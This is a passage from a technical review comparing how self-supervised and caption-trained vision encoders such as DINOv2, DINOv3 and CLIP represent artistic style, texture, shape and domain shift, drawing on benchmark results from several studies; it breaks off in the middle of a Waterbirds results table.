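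DINOv2 and the smaller CLIP model each placed 204 of the 240 non-Surrealist paintings correctly. The gap in their overall scores comes from Surrealism, where DINOv2 got 30 of 80 right and CLIP got 41. The larger CLIP model did better than both, with 83.8% overall. The samples are small, and some of the apparent recognition of style may be recognition of content, since the movements also differ in subject. Impressionists painted many landscapes, for example, and Cubists many still lifes.

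Style can be easy to predict even when it has little effect on overall distances. Ashton also computed silhouette scores for CLIP, which compare a painting's average distance to others in its own movement with its average distance to those in the nearest other movement. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means they overlap. The average was 0.066, although predictions based on five neighbours identified the correct movement 87% of the time.

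### CLIP and DINO features on WikiArt

On the full WikiArt collection, CLIP clearly outperforms DINOv3. Melis, Bilardello and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification*, compared frozen CLS tokens from large versions of both models on about 80,000 paintings in 27 styles. They also predicted genre, such as landscape or portrait, which depends more on what a painting shows.

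| Test | Style, CLIP | Style, DINOv3 | Genre, CLIP | Genre, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to a written description | 41.9% | 27.4% | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| Single nearest neighbour | 70.6% | 63.2% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Linear probe | 69.2% | 65.0% | 84.9% | 83.6% |

CLIP leads DINOv3 by 4 to 15 points on style, but the two are close on genre, so DINOv3's weakness is fairly specific to style. The written-description test is the least informative about the image features, because DINOv3 learns without text and needs a separately trained text encoder for this test.

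Melis and colleagues describe an 80/10/10 split of the paintings but don't mention separating them by painter, so Ashton's objection applies. CLIP's single nearest neighbour predicted style slightly better than a trained probe did. This is unusual and suggests that the objection matters, because it could happen if the nearest painting is often by the same artist. Even so, a probe on DINOv3's features scored 65.0% across 27 styles, far too high for features that had lost all information about style.

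Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *StyleDecoupler*, go further and treat DINOv2's features as representing only content. They argue that training with augmentations suppresses style, while CLIP keeps the aspects of style that captions describe. When they tested artistic image retrieval on WikiArt, the top result was a match 40.0% of the time with DINOv2, 45.8% with MoCo v3 (another self-supervised model) and 58.4% with CLIP. On their own collection of 280,000 artworks, which has more Chinese painting and children's illustration, CLIP's lead over DINOv2 grew to 30 points.

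These results support the claim that DINOv2 gives style less weight, but not that it removes style completely. Jia and colleagues' own method tests this further by subtracting whatever CLIP's features share with a retrained version of DINOv2's, on the assumption that the remainder is style. Adding this step to a version that already used written descriptions raised the WikiArt score from 62.1% to 63.6%, a smaller gain than one would expect if DINOv2's features captured only content. Complete removal would also be surprising given the theorem on content and style, since DINO's augmentations leave much of a painting's style intact.

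DINO features also record the appearance of individual artworks very well. Siméoni and colleagues tested whether an encoder could find the same work in a Metropolitan Museum collection. They report that DINOv3 beat DINOv2, the runner-up, by 10.8 points, and that models trained with text were far behind, except for one that had learned partly from DINOv2. So an encoder can be excellent at recognising a particular painting even if it is mediocre at grouping that painting with others in its style.

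### Searching by content and by style

Painters choose both content and style, so we can't tell from paintings which of the two affects the distance between features more. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* by turning photographs into rough scribbles and having an image generator redraw each scene in different styles. The test set combines 3,000 scenes with 51 styles.

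The table shows how often the nearest image had the same content or the same style as the query. It also shows the normalised mutual information between the k-means clusters and the labels, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from captioned images.

| Encoder | Nearest has same content | Nearest has same style | Clusters match content | Clusters match style |
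|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 70.2% | 27.4% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ALIGN | 68.6% | 38.8% | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | 58.9% | 39.6% | 0.37 | 0.58 |

In DINOv2's features, content clearly dominates style on these images. But guessing among 51 styles would give about 2%, so a score of 27.4% doesn't show that style is missing. An encoder that puts versions of the same scene close together will also score lower on style, however much style information it has, because each image has only one nearest neighbour and the other versions of its scene are mostly in other styles.

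Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of style information in DINOv2 features by training an extra network on the frozen features, using style and content labels. On scenes the network had not trained on, its output ranked an image of the right style first 73.0% of the time. The network's only input was the DINOv2 vector, so that vector must contain much more information about style than its distances suggest. The same approach reached about 93% with both CLIP and ALIGN, so the style information in DINOv2 seems to be less complete, or harder to extract, than in these caption-trained models.

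Images with the "same content" here are versions of a scene made from one scribble, so they share a layout as well as a subject. DINOv2 may be matching outlines and positions, and content's lead could be smaller in a test that showed the same kind of object in different arrangements.

Real images can reverse the ranking. On DomainNet, the nearest neighbour in DINOv2's features came from the same domain 81.9% of the time and showed the same kind of object 61.0% of the time. But DomainNet has six domains and 345 kinds of object, so a match in domain is much easier to get by chance, and these figures don't establish that domain dominates either. The ranking depends as much on how the images vary and how finely the labels divide them as on the encoder.

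DINOv2 matches images by texture about as well as CLIP does, though it is weaker on artistic style. Li and colleagues also searched the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 categories, such as "braided". The nearest image had the right texture 75.8% of the time with DINOv2 and 74.7% with CLIP. In the same kind of search on WikiArt, DINOv2 scored 51.6% and CLIP 68.1%.

### Shape against texture

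Most research on texture asks a different question: whether a network recognises objects by their texture or by their shape. The usual test uses cue-conflict images, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. A style-transfer program combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, for instance a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. If the network answers "keyboard", that counts as a shape decision, and "elephant" counts as a texture decision. With nₛ shape decisions and nₜ texture decisions,

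shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Answers that match neither object are not counted. Geirhos and colleagues found that people mostly chose the shape, while convolutional networks, which build their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, mostly chose the texture.

By this test, self-supervised training doesn't reliably change the preference. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four ResNet-50 networks, one trained with labels and three without. It also introduces a new test, in which each image shows either a bare outline or a patchwork of surface texture. A network's score is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's rank among its guesses, so 1 means the correct label always came first.

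| Training | Shape bias, cue conflict | Outlines alone | Textures alone | Shape preference, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| DINO | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Cue-conflict tests evidently measure something different from tests that show outlines or textures alone. DINO appears the most texture-bound of the four models on cue-conflict images, but it recognises bare outlines best, and textures almost as well as the supervised network does.

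Kim and colleagues make three criticisms of the cue-conflict method. First, the images are often unclear, and people identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. Second, the ratio doesn't measure how well a network recognises anything, so a network with 8% of its answers matching the shape and 2% matching the texture gets the same 0.8 as one with 80% and 20%. Third, the test includes only 16 broad categories, so a network whose first guess is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list.

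Another problem, found in older studies, is that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that masking the texture outside the object raised a supervised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 66%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) compared an anchor image with one of the same shape and one of the same texture. When the objects were on a white background, vision transformers, CLIP and a model trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera favoured shape 70% to 80% of the time, while a supervised ResNet-50 favoured it only slightly.

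### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. Cutting the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces breaks up an object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its local shapes. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakens texture. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

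| | Overall shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance drops far more when local shapes are broken than when texture is weakened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it relies mainly on texture. Better training removes much of this weakness without changing the architecture. But by the study's own measure, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so the 80% figure understates how much the network depends on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter isolates one cue perfectly.

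The critics' tests also give conflicting results. Kim and colleagues applied both Burgert's test and their own to the three self-supervised ResNet-50s, and only their own showed a significant shift toward shape (p = 0.009, against p = 0.19 for Burgert's). They had assumed that self-supervised training should increase reliance on shape. They took the result that matched this assumption as evidence that their test works, so using the same result as evidence about self-supervised learning would be circular.

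The evidence on DINOv2 itself is more consistent. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in all three DINOv2 models they examined, using both cue-conflict images and their own images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) supports this finding with an independent test. It uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network must recognise both images to score, so local texture alone can't be enough. The base-sized DINOv2 model recognised both images in 61% of pairs, compared with 24% for a supervised transformer and 78% for the caption-trained SigLIP. Chance is below 2%.

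DINOv2 depends on long-range comparisons to do this. The score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let patches in the model's middle layers exchange information only with close neighbours, but changed little when they blocked exchange with close neighbours instead.

These results don't imply that DINOv2 discards texture. Kim and colleagues found that, within the DINOv2 family, ImageNet accuracy rose with both texture and shape recognition. All these tests measure a classifier's decisions about objects, and a classifier can ignore information that the features contain. For example, CLIP responds to missing cues most like people do and loses little performance when texture is weakened, yet it also separates artistic styles best.

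### How networks and people group textures

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, studied textures with no objects to recognise. They took 5,640 natural textures and had three algorithms produce simplified versions of each. One makes blocky black-and-white patterns, one makes grey textures with some of the original structure, and one makes colour textures close to the original.

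To compare two sets of features, A and B, they found each image's nearest neighbour in A and looked up its rank among that image's neighbours in B. For N images, the information imbalance is

II = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is that rank for image i. If A's neighbours are also the closest in B, every rank is 1 and II is nearly 0. If the two are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and II is about 1.

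For every kind of texture, an image's nearest neighbours in the features of DINOv2, CLIP or iGPT (a transformer trained to generate images) predicted its neighbours in the other two well. The neighbours in VGG-19, an older convolutional network, matched theirs only weakly for synthetic textures and more closely for natural textures and objects. In DINOv2, a natural texture and its grey and colour versions had largely the same neighbours, while the blocky version's neighbours were less similar. In VGG-19, there was almost no such overlap between versions.

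Fifty-one people then saw three greyscale textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. They confused the natural, grey and colour versions with one another most often and spotted the blocky ones easily. Their accuracy on each pair of texture types correlated significantly with the distance between the two types in all three transformers, including DINOv2, but not in VGG-19.

This comparison is coarse because it covers only six pairs of texture types. The study averaged the transformers' features over all patches, which discards position. A synthetic texture moves the pattern's elements around, so any position information left in VGG-19's features would make VGG-19 look worse. The study also used patch tokens and picked the best-matching layers, so its results may not hold for the final CLS token.

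### Captions, training images and architecture

De Paolis and colleagues suggest that VGG-19 may differ from the three transformers mainly because of architecture, which the three share. Training data could also play a part. The study lists ImageNet as the training set for all four models, but DINOv2 was trained on a much larger collection and CLIP on captioned web images. Architecture does seem to have some effect on how much a model relies on texture. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found a stronger shape bias in vision transformers than in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, both with ImageNet labels and with CLIP training, although the gap was marginal with CLIP.

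CLIP's lead on artistic style may come from training on captions. A caption may well include "impressionist" or "watercolour", which would reward an encoder for telling such styles apart. ALIGN also trains on captions, and it matched CLIP in the search for images of the same style even though its image encoder is convolutional. Architecture can't explain CLIP's lead over DINO, since the DINO and CLIP models in these comparisons are nearly all vision transformers.

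But they were also trained on different images than DINOv2, whose training set was mostly built around ImageNet's categories and contained few artworks. A model trained on more paintings may separate them better, with or without captions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare two encoders of the same design, trained on the same images, one with captions and one without. None of these studies trained such a pair.

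## From photographs to sketches, paintings and other domains

Researchers usually test transfer across domains by training a linear probe on ImageNet's photographs and applying it unchanged to related datasets with the same classes. This shows, for example, whether a classifier that learned tigers from photographs can recognise one in a drawing. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. For contrast, ImageNet-A contains real photographs selected because an earlier network misclassified them.

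### Photograph probes on drawings

In 2023, Oquab and colleagues ran all three tests on frozen features.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-G | 86.2% | 87.8% | 66.4% | 63.8% |
| DINOv2, largest | 86.5% | 78.8% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.3% | 74.4% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| DINOv2, base | 84.5% | 63.3% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| DINOv2, small | 81.1% | 53.7% | 41.2% | 33.5% |
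| iBOT | 82.3% | 51.0% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| MAE | 76.6% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 10.2% |

The largest DINOv2 model and OpenCLIP have about the same accuracy on ImageNet. OpenCLIP leads by 9.0 points on renditions and 3.9 on sketches, while DINOv2 leads by 12.1 points on the hard photographs. DINOv2 also has a much lower error on ImageNet-C (28.2 against 45.3), which adds noise, blur and weather effects to photographs. DINOv2 is therefore weaker than OpenCLIP mainly on images that aren't photographs.

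Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A can't be compared directly with ImageNet scores, because each covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Those classes may be easier or harder than average, and a test with fewer classes can offer fewer wrong answers. OpenCLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that paintings are easier to classify than photographs. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, which allows a rough comparison. From ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy drops by 24.0 points for DINOv2 and 19.8 for OpenCLIP. Any encoder would lose some accuracy on sketches, since a few pencil lines may not be enough to tell two breeds of terrier apart.

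Model size matters far more on these tests than on ImageNet. From the smallest DINOv2 model to the largest, accuracy rises by 5.4 points on ImageNet, 21.3 on sketches, 25.1 on renditions and 42.4 on hard photographs. This is partly because ImageNet leaves less room for improvement. The error rate falls by 29% on ImageNet, 36% on sketches, 54% on renditions and 64% on hard photographs, so by this measure sketches benefit only a little more than ordinary photographs.

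Training method matters as well as size. Oquab and colleagues trained the large model once from scratch and once to match the outputs of the largest model. Matching raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 86.3%, and a combined score for ImageNet-A, -R and -Sketch from 69.5 to 74.5. The small DINOv2 model, which also learned by matching, beats the much larger iBOT network on renditions and sketches despite a lower ImageNet score.

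### Captions or more drawings

OpenCLIP's lead on drawings, like CLIP's lead on artistic style, could come from its training images or its captions. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion web images. These may include more drawings than DINOv2's training set, which was built mostly around ImageNet.

Captions could help because the captions of a photograph and a cartoon of a tiger may both include the word "tiger", so training on them rewards an encoder for giving the two images similar features. DINOv2's training has no such direct link. In the augmentation graph, captions could strengthen the connections between images of the same class in different domains, which is the condition for transfer.

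Oquab and colleagues trained a version of DINOv2 on random web images, which probably include more drawings than the curated set. This came close to testing the effect of the training images, but they reported only one test with unusual images for that version, ImageNet-A. Its accuracy there was 59.4%, compared with 73.9% for the version trained on the curated set. That is a loss of 14.5 points, compared with 2.5 points on ImageNet.

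Newer encoders provide better evidence. Siméoni and colleagues repeated the tests in 2025 at a higher image resolution, so DINOv2's scores differ from those above.

| Encoder | Text in training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | No | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | No | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | No | 75.6% | 64.0% | 71.6% | 31.2 |
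| Franca | No | 67.6% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 40.0 |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 85.2% | 64.0% | 81.6% | 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | Yes | 82.3% | 67.1% | 74.5% | 29.5 |

DINOv3 comes within about a point of the best text-trained encoders on both renditions and sketches, so an encoder doesn't need captions to transfer well to drawings. Captions don't guarantee it either. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion weights, does slightly worse than DINOv2 on sketches. (Networks trained on billions of labelled images have reached 94.3% on ImageNet-R, but under a different test procedure.)

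DINOv3's greater size alone can't explain its gains, because Web-DINO is about as large and does worse than DINOv2 on every test in the table. The remaining explanations are the training images and the details of training. DINOv3's images came from public Instagram posts (*UltraBench 2*, 2026), and people post plenty of art there. DINOv3 plausibly improved because it was trained on more drawings, but this is a guess until someone counts the drawings in each training set or, better, compares two encoders trained with and without them.

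ImageNet scores are also a poor predictor of performance in other domains. Franca, another self-supervised encoder, is only 2.5 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 15.9 points behind on sketches.

Transfer scores don't show whether the features of a sketch lack class information or encode it along different directions from those the probe learned on photographs. Training a second probe on sketches would separate the two cases. *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models* makes the related criticism that these experiments mostly report accuracy on a few benchmarks, which gives little insight into how encoders represent the change of domain.

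### Distances between domains

A more direct approach is to measure how far apart the domains lie in feature space. In *RADAR*, Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) asked whether such measurements can predict which extra domains are worth adding to a training set. For example, training on paintings as well may or may not improve a classifier meant for photographs.

The simplest measure is the distance between the average features of two domains. RADAR instead follows images through the encoder's layers. Let hₗ(x) be the features of image x after layer l. The direct step from there to the next layer has length |hₗ₊₁(x) − hₗ(x)|. Now take a detour through the features of another image x′, and compute how much longer it is:

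d = (|hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)| + |hₗ₊₁(x) − hₗ(x′)|) / |hₗ₊₁(x) − hₗ(x)| − 1

If the direct step has length 2 and the two legs of the detour have length 3 each, d is 2. RADAR also records the angle between the two legs. Over 12 consecutive steps, these two measurements give 24 numbers for each pair of images. The method collects these numbers for pairs within one domain and for pairs that span two domains, fits a probability distribution to each collection, and measures how much the distributions differ.

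Cadet and colleagues tested the predictions by training small classifiers on frozen features from one domain, with and without a second domain added, and recording the change in accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and that change, averaged over layers. A useful measure should have a strongly negative correlation, because adding a more distant domain should help less. The figures for average features are derived from the study's reported improvements over that baseline.

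| Benchmark | CLIP, RADAR | CLIP, average features | DINOv3, RADAR | DINOv3, average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | −0.53 | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| OfficeHome | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| PACS | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

RADAR predicts moderately well on DomainNet, hardly at all on OfficeHome, and in the wrong direction on PACS. Transfer tended to be better between PACS domains whose average DINOv3 features were further apart. PACS has only four domains, so a few pairs could easily account for this result. Still, it fits the theory, in which the distance between domains and the success of transfer depend on separate conditions.

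Cadet and colleagues attribute the failure on PACS to the moderate separation between its domains. They compared distances between domain averages with the distances that artificial corruption produces in ImageNet photographs. In CLIP, most domains in DomainNet and OfficeHome were about as far apart as mildly corrupted photographs are from clean ones. Distances between PACS domains were similar to those produced by moderate corruption, a level at which RADAR also predicted poorly. Distances in DINOv3 were broadly similar, though PACS reached the range of severe corruption. DomainNet's "quickdraw" images, which are rough doodles, were an exception and lay very far from photographs and paintings.

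These distances come from the first layer, before most of the network's processing. They show how different the domains look at a low level, but give very little information about how far apart the final features are. Later layers could move the features of a painted dog closer to those of a photographed dog, or further away.

### Two electron microscopes

Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026), in *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?*, studied finished features using two sets of electron microscope images. The task in both is to outline mitochondria, the energy-producing structures inside cells. One set shows a mouse's hippocampus and the other the nerve cord of a fruit fly larva. Both sets contain grey images of nerve tissue that look fairly similar to a layperson.

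In features from the large DINOv2 model, the two sets didn't overlap in a plot of the two leading directions of variance, and a linear probe told them apart with 100% accuracy. The Fréchet distance between them, which compares the averages and spreads of two groups of features, was 79.3.

The plot is more informative than the probe's perfect score, because it shows that the difference between the sets dominates the features. A perfect score was almost inevitable. The images are consecutive slices through a few blocks of tissue, so test slices closely resemble training slices, and the probe has only a few hundred labelled slices to separate in 1,024 dimensions. The sets also differ in species, tissue and type of microscope, and calling all of this "domain" hides that some of it is a difference in what the images show.

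Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann then adapted the encoder to the task with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true mitochondria on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | Mouse only | Fly only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.717 |
| DINOv2, adapted | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
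| DINOv3, frozen | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.793 |
| DINOv3, adapted | 0.838 | 0.875 | 0.847 |
| OpenCLIP, frozen | 0.568 | 0.573 | 0.582 |
| OpenCLIP, adapted | 0.624 | 0.679 | 0.728 |

Adaptation reduced the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 to 45.0, but the probe still identified the set every time. One model still handled both sets about as well as separate models did. A single classifier can therefore learn two domains even when the encoder keeps them far apart, as SwAV's separable domains also suggested. But each model was trained on images from every set it was tested on, so these scores don't show whether a model trained only on the mouse set would work on the fly set.

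### Guessing which dataset an image came from

The source of an image has much less influence on DINOv2's features when the images are web photographs. The evidence comes from a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a network guesses which collection an image belongs to. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trained three modern networks to tell apart YFCC, CC and DataComp, all large collections of web images. The networks were right 84% to 87% of the time. In an earlier study, 20 human experts were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

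Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected that the networks were detecting the images' original size. The collections differ in typical image size, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint traces. To check, they generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Other networks, trained only on the distortions that resizing causes, identified the collection 88% to 89% of the time, more often than networks trained on the images themselves.

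They then compressed the small DINOv2 model's features to 20 dimensions and grouped the images into three clusters without using labels.

| Method | Three collections | Five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Clusters of DINOv2 features | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Linear probe on DINOv2 features | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 with its last stage retrained | 85.7% | 70.4% |

The clusters barely match the collections, with a normalised mutual information of only 0.07 out of 1. Larger DINOv2 models matched the collections no better, although they were much better at clustering CIFAR-10 by class (96.4% for the large model, 81.8% for the small one). The source of a web image therefore doesn't dominate these features.

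Saleknia and Sabokrou go further and argue that DINOv2's training largely strips out traces of image size, because the network has to match crops at different scales. The linear probe gives a reason to doubt this. Using the same frozen features, it identifies the source twice as often as guessing would, so the features still contain a good deal of information about the source. That information might reflect real differences in subject matter, traces of resizing, or both. Running the meaningless textures through the probe would help distinguish these possibilities.

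The three web collections differ from the microscope images in this respect because they consist largely of ordinary photographs of ordinary things, which leaves little for the features to separate. DomainNet, where an image's nearest neighbour in DINOv2 usually came from the same domain, lies between the web collections and the microscope images.

### Finding new classes in a new domain

Labels often cover only part of a collection. A museum might have labelled photographs of some kinds of animal and an unlabelled pile of photographs and paintings, some of which show other kinds. The task is to sort the whole pile by animal, whatever the medium. Researchers call this generalized category discovery under domain shift. It is harder than the ImageNet tests because a method that sorts by whatever varies most may separate paintings from photographs instead of cats from dogs.

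*Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shift* (Feng and Ge, 2025) compared several methods on DomainNet. All started from the original DINO, and Feng and Ge's method retrained only the last layer. SimGCD, the baseline, does not account for domain. HiLo, as Feng and Ge describe it, trains separate domain and class features to share as little information as possible, and mixes patches from different images during training.

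Feng and Ge's own method, FREE, works on images before they reach the encoder. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The low-frequency amplitudes carry much of an image's overall colour and style, while the phases carry more of the shapes. FREE first estimates which unlabelled images come from the new domain by comparing their amplitudes with those of the labelled photographs. It then matches a photograph with an image from the new domain that seems to show the same class, gives the photograph that image's low-frequency amplitudes, and trains the network on the result. This changes the photograph's style but leaves the object in place, which DINO's augmentations do not do.

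The table shows the percentage of images that each method grouped correctly. Each row is a separate experiment that combined photographs with one other domain.

| Other domain | Photographs: SimGCD | HiLo | FREE | Other domain: SimGCD | HiLo | FREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 61.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 34.5 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Clipart | 61.6 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 23.9 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| Sketches | 62.4 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 16.4 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
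| Infographics | 52.7 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Doodles | 47.4 | 58.6 | 61.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 8.9 |

Handling domain explicitly helps in every row, but scores outside photographs remain poor. More surprisingly, it also improves accuracy on the photographs themselves. Replacing paintings with doodles in the unlabelled images lowered SimGCD's accuracy on photographs by 14 points and FREE's by 6, so images from a distant domain can evidently make a model worse at sorting those from a familiar one.

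The labels also lose most of their value across domains. FREE scored 78.1% on photographs of classes that had labels and 61.2% on photographs of new classes. On paintings, it scored 46.1% and 44.8% respectively. Labelled photographs of a class seem to have done little to help the method find paintings of it, although the two groups of classes might also differ in difficulty.

Accuracy depends heavily on which images exchange style. When Feng and Ge swapped amplitudes at random, accuracy on paintings was 33.2%, slightly below the baseline. Restricting the swaps by estimated domain raised it to 43.5%, and matching by class as well raised it to 45.6%.

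HiLo's advantage comes only partly from separating domain and class. On a benchmark of bird species with clean and corrupted photographs, it improved on SimGCD by 23 points on the corrupted images and 25 points on the clean ones, so much of the gain must come from something that helps even without a change of domain. The choice of encoder probably limits all these methods too. In the 2023 tests, a close variant of the original DINO scored 37.0% on ImageNet-R, while the base DINOv2 model scored 63.3%.

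### Photographs and depth maps

Depth maps differ from photographs more than paintings do. In a depth map, each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface, so the scene keeps its layout but loses its texture and lighting. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare the base DINOv2 model's features for a photograph and a depth map of the same scene. "Retrained" refers to their modified encoder.

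| Scenes | Photo and its depth map, DINOv2 | Two unrelated photos, DINOv2 | Photo and its depth map, retrained | Two unrelated photos, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi (simulated objects) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| ScanNet (real rooms) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| TartanAir (simulated environments) | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

On MOVi, a photograph and its depth map are almost as dissimilar in DINOv2 as two random photographs, as Kabra and colleagues say, but on TartanAir they are twice as similar as two random photographs. DINOv2 also does better than chance at finding a scene across image types. Given one type of ScanNet image, such as a photograph, and 3,072 candidates of another type, it ranked the right scene first 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.03% for guessing. The features keep some of what the two images share, but the type of image affects distance much more.

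The retraining changes only the last four of the encoder's 12 blocks. It uses photographs, depth maps and segmentation maps, which mark each object as a flat region. For a batch of N scenes, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the photograph of scene i and the depth map of scene j. The alignment loss is

L(align) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a learned constant. The loss falls as each photograph becomes more similar to its own depth map than to the others. The full version averages this over all pairs of image types. A second term, with ten times the weight, penalises any departure from the original DINOv2 features of the same image. With a much lower weight on that second term, the similarity between a photograph and its depth map approached 0.70, but different scenes became harder to tell apart.

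Two further steps make the matching harder to solve with superficial cues. Kabra and colleagues recoloured each map with colours from its photograph, so that a greyscale or rainbow palette wouldn't reveal the type of image. They also blended up to half of the photograph into the map to create intermediate cases. These blends resemble the bridging images that augmentation supplies in the theory.

After retraining, the encoder ranked the right ScanNet scene first 46.1% of the time, ten times as often as before. Kabra and colleagues also trained a linear readout to estimate depth from photographs, then tested it on segmentation maps. Its typical error was 1.54 metres with DINOv2 and 0.53 metres with the retrained encoder. Some of this improvement reflects a better readout overall, since the error on new photographs also fell, from 0.84 to 0.67 metres. On a type of map that neither encoder had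 trained on, the error was 2.00 metres with DINOv2 and 1.08 metres with the retrained encoder.

Aligning the image types seems to have left ImageNet accuracy roughly unchanged. The k-NN accuracy was 81.9% before retraining and 82.0% after. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.8%, which Kabra and colleagues take as a sign that alignment enriches the features, but a weak baseline is a likelier explanation. Oquab and colleagues' probe scored 84.5% on the same DINOv2 model without retraining, which is higher than the retrained encoder's score. The 80.4% baseline is also below the k-NN accuracy, which suggests poor probe settings, as with MoCo v2.

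## When class and background coincide in the training data

A classifier trained on photographs can also fail on other photographs. If each class in the training data usually appears against its own background, the classifier can do well on that data by recognising the background, but it will then fail when the classes appear against different backgrounds.

### Birds on the wrong background

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built the standard test, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of training images in each group.

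| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,486 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,069 |

A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of these images. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the same classifier scores 50% overall and 0% on the two mismatched groups. Researchers therefore usually report accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

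*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) rebuilt the dataset without backgrounds that happened to contain birds and tested several encoders on it.

| Encoder | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land | Worst group after removing location signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
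| DINO | 98.5% | 80.0% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 91.1% |
| DeiT | 98.5% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 99.1% | 81.5% |
| CLIP | 92.0% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 94.8% | 74.4% |

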